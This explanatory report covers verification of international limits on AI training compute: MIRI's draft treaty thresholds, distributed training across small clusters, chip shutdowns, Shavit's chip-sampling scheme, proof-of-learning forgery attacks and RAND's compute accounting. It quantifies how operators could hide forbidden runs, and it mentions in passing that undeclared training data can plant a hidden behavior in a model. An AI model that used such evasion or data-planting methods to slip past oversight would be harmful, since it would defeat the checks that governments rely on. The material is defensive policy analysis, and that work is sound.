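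Each government would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, declare it and bring it under monitoring. Large data centers could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger monitored site, but they could keep using them remotely, as cloud customers do. The government would register the chips' type, number, location and serial numbers, and update the register every 90 days. Owners would have to announce transfers 14 days ahead. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so nobody could hide chips by reporting them broken.

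To keep the inventory complete, the Coalition Technical Body would track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared site. In the talk, Scher estimated that only about three factories in the world make the main processors in these chips, which makes tracking look practical. A factory that the agency could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

The limits on training apply everywhere, including at monitored sites. Developers could freely carry out runs of up to 10^22 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they would have to report the run beforehand, show inspectors their code and data, and use only methods from an approved list. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run at the site before it began. The draft would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. To stop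 developers from building on stronger models that already exist, it would also ban adding more than 10^23 FLOP of training to a finished model. The agency could grant exceptions for uses such as medical software or self-driving cars.

Inspectors at the monitored sites could use cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work to check that nobody was training a forbidden model. If these methods did not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors continuously confirm that they stayed off.

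### How a limit on chips limits computation

Nobody would routinely check what a cluster of 16 H100s was doing. The draft relies on such a cluster being too slow to matter. At 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, it would take:

10^22 ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^6 seconds, or 18 days

10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or five years

Scher and colleagues assume faster training, at 8-bit precision and 50% utilization, and get 7.3 days and two years. The table shows their results for other cluster sizes, and by when they think governments could be monitoring clusters of each size.

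| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Under monitoring by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that two years is also about the longest run worth starting under this treaty, which would slow AI progress. The limit of 16 H100s therefore protects the ban on 10^24 FLOP comfortably if an evader trains at 16 bits and 40% utilization, but leaves almost no margin under the draft's assumptions. The draft acknowledges that the agency may have to lower the limit to eight, which would double the time an evader needs to reach 10^24 FLOP.

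The limit does less to enforce the other thresholds. An unmonitored cluster could pass 10^22 FLOP within weeks, which the authors tolerate because models trained with that much compute have so far seemed harmless. But it could add 10^23 FLOP of training to an existing model in 73 days on their assumptions, or in about six months at 16 bits and 40% utilization. Anyone can download the weights of many strong models, so counting chips cannot enforce the ban on extending them.

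The schedule in the last column is also looser than the treaty text. The text gives governments 120 days to deal with every cluster above the limit, while the schedule allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 H100s, which are very hard to find. Larger clusters have a shorter gap before monitoring begins, but a cluster of 9,000 H100s might not be monitored until day 10, and it could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in 31 hours.

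By another measure, the limits look too strict. Sixteen H100s would need about 76 years to match the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, a model that has caused no catastrophe. The drafters say they chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms keep reducing that amount.

### Capping a total and a rate

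Other proposals set their limits much higher. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests an initial ceiling of 10^25 FLOP per training run. *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre) both put the ceiling at 10^27 FLOP and also cap a cluster's computing rate. Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds side by side. The table adds the shortest time in which a cluster at the rate limit could reach the banned total.

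| Proposal | Banned total | Rate limit | Shortest time to the banned total | Licensing or monitoring begins at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s, outside monitored sites | 2 years | 10^22 FLOP, or more than 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None listed | – | None listed |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 3.2 years | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) |
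| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 116 days | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |

Aguirre's figure of 116 days comes from dividing 10^27 FLOP by 10^20 FLOP per second, which gives 10^7 seconds. At 40% utilization, the run would take about 290 days. Like the breakout time in the Iran deal, this is how long other countries would have to notice a violation and respond. Inspectors visiting every three months would have at least one chance to catch the run before it finished. Without the rate limit, a cluster of a million H100s, slightly smaller than the largest Epoch AI has found, could reach 10^27 FLOP in 12 days at full speed.

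Inspectors can verify the rate limit just by counting chips, and the limit gives them months or years to check the total by other means. The draft by Scher and colleagues uses its rate limit differently, allowing larger clusters only if they are monitored.

All of these rate limits apply to a single cluster, so they depend on what counts as one. An owner who splits 320 H100s among 20 buildings has 20 clusters that are each at the draft's limit. If they could work together without any loss, they would reach the banned total in three months:

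20 × 16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 10^24 FLOP

### What it costs to pool small clusters

The draft would make pooling illegal, since it treats chips "networked to perform workloads together" as a single cluster wherever they are. It also counts chips as one cluster if the connections between their servers exceed 25 gigabits per second, far more than ordinary internet service provides. However, newer training methods can work over ordinary internet service.

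In normal training, chips exchange their results after every step. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites then combine the results. This greatly reduces the traffic between sites but wastes some computation, because the copies diverge between exchanges. Each site also has limited memory, so the developer may have to train a smaller model on more data than is ideal.

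Rahman simulated how much these losses would hinder someone trying to evade the draft's limits. Rahman works at MIRI, as do the people who wrote the draft. The simulation assumes up to two years of training over ordinary 100-megabit internet connections, with no more than 16 H100-equivalents at each site.

| Useful computation | Sites needed | Cost of hardware | Single-site run that would give an equally good model |
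|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-4) | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

"Useful computation" in the table accounts for the losses from splitting training across sites. These losses grow with the number of sites at first. Two sites keep 80% of their computation, seven keep 60%, and 34 keep 37%. The last column also accounts for the mismatch between model size and data. By that measure, $3.8 billion of hardware would produce a model no better than an efficient single-site run with GPT-4's computation. Rahman thinks this measure is too pessimistic when the mismatch is modest, because developers often train smaller models for longer to make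 them cheaper to run.

If only 37% to 60% of the computation on the 20 clusters in the example were useful, they would do about 4 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP of useful work in 90 days and would need five to eight months to reach 10^24 FLOP. But they would still have broken the treaty after 90 days, because it counts all the operations in a run, useful or not.

The results for small numbers of sites are the most reliable. In 2026 a group trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, over the internet with 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, almost half the draft's limit. It matched Meta's older Llama 2 70B with substantially less training data. The simulation's estimates of the losses come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters, so the figures for hundreds or thousands of sites are large extrapolations. Rahman also assumes that the evader has enough data and is willing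 to train for two years. Finishing in six months would require at least four times as many chips.

### How to make pooling harder

Rahman recommends limiting a cluster's memory as well as its speed. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their computing power, so a site that is legal under a speed limit can hold a much larger model than 16 H100s could. A cap of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, would shrink the largest model that fits at one site from 240 billion to 91 billion parameters. Training a model of equal quality would take about five times as many sites, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50% more. The current draft includes this cap. The cap does not affect the cheapest violation in the table, because the two sites that reach 10^24 FLOP each use 16 H100s, which puts them exactly at the memory limit.

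Rahman also recommends a registry of chips that report their location. Distributed training wastes computation, so an evader needs more chips than an ordinary developer would. A registry that covers most of the world's chips makes them hard to get, but most existing chips cannot report their location. Whistleblower programs would help because hundreds of sites need many staff, any of whom might talk. Rahman expects the programs to work well against private evaders but poorly against governments. Financial investigators might notice someone spending hundreds of millions of dollars on chips, and an inspector who finds one site may find evidence of the others.

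Measures aimed at the internet look much less promising. Monitoring traffic would reveal little, because distributed training needs no more bandwidth than a household might use and most traffic is encrypted. Capping everyone's connection speed would hinder private evaders, but it would place an extreme burden on the public.

Most of these countermeasures work better the more sites an evader needs, so they are weakest against the smallest violation. By Parshall's formula for finding clusters hidden in the American electricity grid, inspectors looking for two sites among 235,000 possible hosts would need to visit about 91,000 of them a year to have a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years. The draft allows other countries at most 20 short-notice inspections a year in any one country. A government could search its own territory much more thoroughly, but that would help little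 if the government itself were cheating.

However, a two-site violation may not be very dangerous. The draft treaty sets its limit of 10^24 FLOP below the level at which its authors would expect a model to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms. An evader who wanted ten times as much useful computation would need 34 sites and $31 million, and would be much more exposed to detection.

Better algorithms would erode that safety margin. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lower rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match the original DeepSeek-V3 after a year. At the higher rate, it would come close to GPT-5, which Epoch AI estimates took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training, including distributed training. Its authors call this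 "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no other way to keep the limits effective.

Researchers outside MIRI share the concern about pooling. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls it the strongest argument against governing AI through hardware, and warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

### Chips that are switched off

A chip without power performs no operations, so if inspectors know that a set of chips has been off since a certain date, they know that those chips have contributed nothing to any training run since then. They do not need to estimate utilization or precision, work out whether a job was training or inference, or see the owner's code, data or customers. This is the only case in which counting hardware is enough to establish how it was used. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the reliable fallback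 when every other check leaves doubt, partly because an operator can cut the power to a whole site from a single point.

Inspectors can fairly easily verify that an entire data center is off. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they could measure the power entering the site, check for generators and perhaps use thermal imaging, all without examining the chips. If only some of the chips are off, inspectors need cameras or visits to confirm which ones. Both kinds of shutdown are harder when the building also houses other computers, because cutting all the power would stop those computers too, and leaving it on would give the owner a way to run the AI chips. The draft therefore asks governments to avoid housing AI chips alongside unrelated computers.

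Inspectors would also have to watch continuously. The 696 centrifuges that the Iran deal left idle at Fordow would have needed about seven years, at 1 SWU a year each, to make one bomb's worth of material from natural uranium. By the draft's figures, 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP within three hours of being switched back on. Monthly visits would be too infrequent to catch this. Even continuous monitoring would not detect chips that the owner had never declared.

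The main drawback is that switched-off chips can't do useful work either. Barnett describes a shutdown monitored by a rival country's inspectors as a last resort, because it ends the economic benefits of running existing models. At 2025 prices, a site's 10,000 H100s would be worth about $300 million, and such chips typically have a useful life of only a few years. In 90 days, they could process tens of trillions of tokens for customers. A worldwide shutdown would hurt the United States most, since American companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity.

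Scher and colleagues considered going further and destroying the chips. A country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild its chip industry, instead of hours to restart a data center. They decided the extra time was not clearly worth losing the chips, because they think inspectors can verify what running chips do. Letting members keep using their chips also gives countries a reason to join.

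The number of chips that would have to be switched off depends on how well inspectors can check the ones left running. The authors think current chips have security flaws that would let owners defeat remote monitoring. Until better technology exists, they expect owners will have to either accept on-site inspectors or switch their chips off. Drawing on a 2024 estimate, they think it would take another two to five years to develop secure monitoring built into the chips, and one or two more to add it to existing chips.

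## Shavit's 2023 proposal to sample chips for traces of training

During a forbidden training run, a chip's memory holds part of the model, but the next job overwrites that memory, and cutting the power erases it. An inspector who arrives a week later can count the chips and read their serial numbers, but can't tell what they have computed.

Some chips count their own operations. The H100 has counters for FLOP, memory access and power use, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering. Even an accurate counter would show only a total, not how the operator divided it among jobs.

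Someone therefore has to make a record while the chip is working. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to do this. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained with 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP.) Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights held in its memory, and the operator would keep a detailed record of every training run. Inspectors would then pick chips at random and check that the fingerprints came from the recorded training runs.

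### Fingerprints of the weights

Large models don't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split the weights among many chips. Each chip holds a "shard" of millions or billions of numbers, which change after every training step. Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, should interrupt its work at random moments and copy the shard to the operator's own storage. His calculations assume this happens about once every ten days.

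The firmware also computes a hash of the shard, a short string calculated from the data so that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash. The chip either keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The hash commits the operator to the weights without revealing them. If inspectors later ask for the data behind the hash, only the original shard will match.

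The snapshots have to come at random times, because an operator who knew the schedule could load fake weights just before each one. They also have to be rare, because the chips in a large run work in step and pausing one can hold up all the others.

The record is trustworthy only if the chip refuses to run any firmware that its maker has not signed, including older versions without the logging function. Nvidia has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on gaming chips. The firmware must also locate the weights in memory, and their location differs from one program to another. Shavit suggests also saving a copy of the running code so that a verifier can work out the location afterward.

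An owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat these protections, so Shavit doesn't rely on chips to report remotely. Most such attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector could see, especially if the maker adds packaging that shows signs of tampering.

### The training transcript and the inspection

An inspector can't learn anything from a hash alone about the run that produced it, so the operator keeps a training transcript. The transcript contains the code and settings, the training data in the order the model processed it, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights saved at intervals. The operator must keep transcripts for small runs too, because an inspector can't tell from a single shard how large the run was.

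An inspector, working at the data center or a neutral site, confirms the serial number of each selected chip, reads its hashes and looks for tampering. The operator must then supply a transcript that accounts for each hash. Repeating every run in full would take as much computing power as the original training, so the verifier repeats only selected stretches and checks that they lead from one checkpoint to the next and to the logged shard.

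To protect trade secrets, the operator at first gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript. The operator then loads the real data and weights onto a "trusted cluster" with no connection to the outside world. The cluster confirms that they match the hashes and repeats the computation, and the verifier learns only whether the check succeeded. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such mutually trusted equipment "a tall order" for rival governments.

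Once the verifier accepts a transcript, the same cluster can use it to check compliance with many kinds of rules. The transcript shows the total computation, the kind of data and the share of reinforcement learning. The cluster can also run the finished model on agreed tests.

### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip, because a large run leaves traces on many of them. They need only find one. Shavit's formula for the size of the sample, split here into two steps, is:

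q = (H ÷ (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm))

s = (ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)) × (Tm ÷ T)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period |
| p | Desired probability of catching the run |
| q | Chance that a randomly drawn chip took part in the run and holds a snapshot of it |
| H | Size of the run, in FLOP |
| a | FLOP that one chip can perform in a day |
| T | Length of the run, in days |
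| C | Total number of chips in the fleet |
| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day |
| Tm | Length of a monitoring period, in days |

The run needs H ÷ (a × T) chips, and dividing this by C gives their share of the fleet. The second bracket in the first line is the chance that a participating chip has saved at least one snapshot. If inspectors draw s chips, the chance that none of them reveals the run is (1 − q)^s. The second line gives the sample size that makes this chance small enough, allowing for repeated inspections if the run lasts longer than one monitoring period.

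Suppose an operator has 100,000 H100s and uses some of them for a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days. Each chip can do 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day at its 16-bit peak and saves a snapshot every ten days on average. For a 90% chance of detection with monthly inspections:

chips in the run = 9.9 × 10^24 ÷ (8.64 × 10^19 × 30) ≈ 3,820, or 3.8% of the fleet

q = 0.0382 × (1 − e^(−3)) ≈ 0.0363

s = ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0363) ≈ 62.3

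The inspectors therefore have to examine 63 chips that month. Shavit's table gives 771 chips a year for a run of this size, or about the same number each month. Shavit assumes that the operator spreads the run over a year, using 314 chips. Each month's sample would then have a 17% chance of finding the run, and the chance of finding it at some point in the year would be 90%.

An operator therefore gains little by training slowly on fewer chips. Shavit finds that making a run up to a hundred times longer lowers the probability of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for less time makes detection more likely, because the same number of snapshots is spread across more chips.

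The formula assumes that chips run at their full rated speed, which favors the evader. At 40% utilization, the 30-day run would need about 9,550 chips, and inspecting 25 would be enough.

The formula also favors the inspectors by assuming that any snapshot from a run proves a violation. A snapshot from early in the run doesn't, because the operator could have stopped before reaching the limit. Shavit therefore guarantees the stated probability only for runs of at least 2H. To keep the threshold at H, inspectors can use H/2 in the formula, which roughly doubles the sample.

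The number of inspections varies greatly with the size of the run and of the fleet. The table shows Shavit's results for a year of monthly inspections, with the same snapshot rate and a 90% chance of detection. GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and PaLM is one that Google released in 2022.

| Size of run | H100s needed to finish in a year | Inspections, fleet of 1,000 | Inspections, fleet of 100,000 | Inspections, fleet of 10 million |
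|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP (PaLM) | 82 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 4,030 | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP | 412,000 | – | – | 58 |

A dash means the fleet is too small to finish the run in a year. In most other cases, the number of inspections is close to 2.4 times the fleet size divided by the number of chips in the second column. A fleet ten times as large requires ten times as many inspections, while a run ten times as large requires a tenth as many.

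Inspectors need to sample more chips as the fleet grows because they are looking for a fixed number of chips, which become a smaller share of the total. An opinion poll, by contrast, estimates a share of the population, so it can use about the same sample size for a small country as for a large one.

### Inspectors for the whole world

Several companies could each lend a few chips to a forbidden training run, especially if their government told them to. Auditing one company would then reveal little. Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as a single fleet, which requires a much larger sample.

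Shavit estimated how many inspectors the proposal would need after several more years of growth in chip production. He assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a training run of about 10^25 FLOP. For a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, the work would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

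Shavit's fleet had the capacity of 30 million H100s. Epoch AI's total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is about two-thirds of that. The number of inspections depends on the combined speed of the fleet, so on Shavit's other assumptions the same task would take:

232 × 20.2 ÷ 30 ≈ 156 inspectors

This number will rise as companies install more chips. It would also double to 312 if the operator trained at 8-bit precision, which Shavit didn't consider. The size of the run affects the number more. Catching runs of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, would take about 1,500 inspectors at 16-bit precision, while catching runs of 10^26 FLOP would take about 15.

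These rough figures suggest that the number of inspectors is unlikely to be an obstacle for the largest runs. However, nobody has tested whether one person can check 1,000 chips a year, or about four every working day. The estimate also leaves out the staff and computing power needed to verify transcripts. It treats all chips alike, but a violator could use fewer chips by choosing the fastest ones. Inspectors could compensate by sampling fast chips more often.

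### Undeclared chips are never in the sample

These probabilities apply only to chips on the list the inspectors sample from. If the operator in the worked example had never declared the 3,820 chips used for the run, the chance of finding one would be zero instead of 90%, even if the inspectors examined every declared chip. Shavit's method therefore relies on a complete inventory. About a million H100-equivalents may be missing from Epoch AI's count, which would be enough for about 260 such runs at once.

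Shavit's design therefore includes a "chip-owner directory", a registry like those in other proposals. An international group of governments would keep it. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. If chips disappeared between the factory and their final owner, the most recent holder would be responsible.

Random inspections would also help keep this directory accurate, because they can reveal that an owner has secretly sold a listed chip. But if a chip was never listed, inspectors would not notice its absence.

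Checks that sample computations instead of chips have the same weakness. A commenter on *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for checking computation, objected that the scheme would fail if a government could build data centers without the verifier's knowledge. The reply was that this was true and that the solutions were more political than technical.

The directory is also closer to practical use than the rest of the design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judged in April 2026 that a chip registry needed engineering work but no fundamental research. The paper classed Shavit's method of proving what a chip had trained as plausible but without a working prototype.

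### Proof-of-learning and its weaknesses

The hardest technical problem is making sure the transcript is genuine. Shavit builds on proof-of-learning, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues developed for other purposes in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). They wanted to let the owner of a stolen model prove having trained it, and to let a company that outsourced its training check the work.

In their method, the trainer saves checkpoints and records which data the model processed between them. A verifier picks pairs of neighboring checkpoints and repeats the recorded steps from the earlier one. If the result is close enough to the later checkpoint, that part of the record passes. The match can't normally be exact, because small differences in how chips order and round their calculations make repeated runs of the same training diverge.

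Jia and colleagues argued that faking such a record would take at least as much work as honest training. Other researchers soon published attacks challenging this. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that some earlier attacks worked only against weak settings, but that the method had deeper flaws. Their own attacks succeeded across different settings and took a fraction of the work earlier attacks required. They concluded that nobody could build a provably secure version without a better understanding of how training works. The critique's eight authors included all seven who had proposed the original method.

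Treaty verification is even more demanding. A model thief wants to avoid the cost of training, so they have no use for a forgery that costs more than honest training. But a government hiding a forbidden run might be willing to spend twice the cost of the run on forging its transcript, and it would have the real transcript to work from.

Shavit suggests several ways to make forgery harder. At the start of a run, the chip could log a hash of the planned data and settings. The operator doesn't yet know what weights a future snapshot will capture, so it can't prepare a false plan that leads to them. The verifier could also keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a forger can't prepare for them.

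An operator might instead report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to begin from random weights that a known program generates from a short number called a seed. A verifier can regenerate those weights and compare them with the reported ones. But developers often continue training an existing model, and under this rule they would also have to supply its earlier transcript. Someone who starts from a model downloaded from the internet usually does not have that transcript.

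### Testing whether a model has seen its data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed cheaper tests that a verifier can apply to the whole transcript. The most useful one relies on the fact that a model is unusually good at predicting text it has just processed, and that this advantage then fades. They measure it for each piece of data:

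memorization = average error on text kept out of training − error on this piece of data

In a genuine transcript, memorization of each batch of training data is highest at the checkpoint right after it. An invented checkpoint lacks this pattern, and the pattern also breaks where someone has joined the records of two different runs. Baker and colleagues warn that rerunning random stretches of training would probably miss such a join, because it affects only one point in the record.

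Choi and colleagues also tie the starting weights and the order of the data to the dataset, by combining hashes of all the data into the seed that determines both. Changing a single bit of one document gives a completely different order, so an operator can't easily find a false dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

They tested these ideas mainly on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and on published models with up to a billion parameters. Checking 1% of the data took about 1.3% as much computation as the training. The tests detected invented checkpoints, joined records and cases where the trainer had skipped some of the declared data.

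Undeclared extra data was harder to find, because a verifier can't test a model's memory of documents the verifier doesn't know about. Large additions cause an unusual jump in the weights, which shows the verifier which stretch of training to repeat, but a modest addition in a few places may go undetected. This matters less for a limit on total computation, since a small addition changes the total only slightly, than for a ban on particular kinds of data, since a small amount can be enough to plant a hidden behavior.

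The tests also don't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training examples during training. Neither the seed nor Shavit's hash of the planned data can cover examples that don't yet exist. This gap matters more now that developers rely on reinforcement learning for their most capable models.

### What researchers had built by 2026

Later systems differ in when they check the work. In *PoTS* (2025), an auditor checks individual steps during training to catch tampering early. In *OVIG* (2026), the trainer commits to a series of saved states after training ends, and a committee then reruns randomly chosen intervals between them.

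The most complete system comes from Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, published in September. Their software records a compact fingerprint of the weights after every update and repeats a random 1% of the updates to check them. If a trainer cheats in 460 updates, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − 0.99^460 ≈ 99%

In their experiments, this caught almost all undeclared additions large enough to affect a model's behavior, including many that the memorization tests missed. They ran the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. The slowdown is close to the 20% overhead that Shavit gave as an example of what operators would be much less willing to accept than 1%.

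Liu and Sharma built the system to make research papers more trustworthy, not to verify treaties. Part of it is a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own computer, and the system is secure only if the trainer can't alter or imitate that program. This assumption may be reasonable for academic researchers, but a government's hackers would be much more capable. The certificate also covers only the run that the trainer chooses to submit. It doesn't show what the trainer's other chips were doing, or what the same chips did the week before.

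Cryptography might eventually remove the need to trust either the trainer's computer or a shared cluster. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the data in it. Shavit rejected this approach as far too slow for large models, and Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that it would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a design that would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training, because it proves only randomly chosen parts of the work.

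Their design requires training to be exactly repeatable, down to the last bit. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, this added an overhead of 1.6% to 8.2%. Exact repetition would also help Shavit's scheme, because a forger could no longer hide false steps within the allowed margin of error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a usable prototype of their whole system to take about three years. It would not at first cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

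### Old chips, other workloads and small runs

Shavit acknowledges that the scheme might not cover chips already sold. When he wrote, companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments might be unable to upgrade these chips or even find them. He expected them to matter less as newer chips became faster, but this depends on the newer chips having the logging function. As of April 2026 there was no working prototype, and companies had kept installing chips without the function, so the stock that governments would have to upgrade or replace was many times larger than in 2023. Newer chips such as the H100 do have some of the security features that the firmware would need.

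AI chips also run other programs, such as climate models, which have no neural network weights to record. Shavit knew of no simple way for the firmware to tell these jobs from training, so some chips would have to be exempt. The guarantee would then apply only to the chips that the operator agreed to have monitored. Sampling reveals no more about an exempt chip than about an undeclared one, although the verifier knows where the exempt chip is and can press the operator to include it. Inference is easier because a chip serving customers holds the weights of a finished model, and Shavit suggested that a verifier could check snapshots of them in much the same way.

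The scheme also can't practically catch small training runs, because that would take too many inspections. Finding a run the size of GPT-3 in a fleet of 10 million H100s would take 2.43 million inspections a year, or nearly one for every four chips. People can also train small models, or adapt larger ones, on gaming hardware, which the scheme deliberately does not cover. Shavit accepts this limit because enforcing rules at that scale would mean monitoring people's personal computers, which he considers unacceptable.

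## RAND's method for balancing chip-hours against declared work

Shavit's scheme needs chips that record their own work, and nobody has yet built the firmware for it. In a July 2025 working paper for RAND, Baker and colleagues described a check that could cover existing chips because it uses instruments outside them. The verifier measures how long the chips ran, calculates how much of that time the declared work needed, and checks whether the operator could have fitted a forbidden run into the remaining time.

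Baker and colleagues call this method compute accounting. *Governing Through the Cloud* had used the term for estimating how much computation a customer used, without comparing the estimate with declared uses. The RAND version is closer to a nuclear material balance, although inspectors have to infer how many chip-hours a piece of work should have taken, while they can weigh uranium directly.

### The four subgoals

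Baker and colleagues treat their four checks as subgoals that together would establish compliance:

| Subgoal | What the verifier must establish | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Declared work took place as described | The operator submits records of a run that never happened |
| 1.B | Declared work obeys the rules | The operator openly trains on prohibited biological data |
| 2.A | Known data centers do no large undeclared work | The operator trains a secret model on declared chips |
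| 2.B | Nobody has large undeclared clusters | The operator builds a hidden data center |

Compute accounting serves subgoal 2.A, but it can't work alone. An operator could declare a fictitious run to explain the hours that a forbidden run used, so the verifier must first confirm the declared work, for example by rerunning samples of it. The balance also omits chips in hidden data centers. Accounting does make false records harder to produce, because forging a training record takes computing power, and an operator whose chip-hours are all explained has none left for forgery.

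An operator could also split a forbidden run evenly between declared and hidden chips, so that each half is too small to notice. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit. Under the limit of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty, compute accounting would then have to rule out an undeclared run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

RAND's researchers also considered accounting for other resources that AI needs, but electricity and water have too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little space for inspectors to find. Other researchers have adopted the framework. For instance, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) uses its subgoals to define what the paper's own method covers.

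### Dividing declared work by an assumed utilization

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to draw up the account. The most direct assumes that the operator did its declared work efficiently:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

The verifier can calculate the declared operations, which are those the model needs, from the number of parameters and training tokens. To find the total chip-hours, the verifier could put electricity meters on the equipment that supplies each server, and use cameras and tamper-evident seals to stop anyone from bypassing the meters. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. Baker and colleagues think counting chip-hours needs no significant research, since the industry already bills by the chip-hour.

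Suppose an operator runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 720 hours. That is 7.2 million chip-hours. The operator declares one training run of 10^25 FLOP, and the verifier assumes 40% utilization at 16-bit precision. This is a reasonable figure for well-run training: *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 on H100s. The declared run then explains:

10^25 ÷ (10^15 × 3,600 × 0.4) ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours

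About 260,000 chip-hours, or 4% of the total, remain unexplained. At 40% utilization, they could support a run of about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, below the threshold of 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

If the operator's engineers had actually achieved 50%, however, the declared run would have needed only 5.6 million chip-hours. The other 1.6 million could supply about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times MIRI's limit, while the verifier's account would still show 4% unexplained.

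| Real utilization | Chip-hours the declared run needed | Chip-hours left over | Largest undeclared run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.9 million | 0.3 million | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 45% | 6.2 million | 1.0 million | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 50% | 5.6 million | 1.6 million | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 60% | 4.6 million | 2.6 million | 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP |

In this example, underestimating utilization by one percentage point hides as much computation as leaving 250 chips out of the inventory. Careful inspectors are unlikely to miss 250 chips out of 10,000, but they could easily misjudge utilization by several points. The error in utilization therefore determines how much computation an operator can hide on declared chips.

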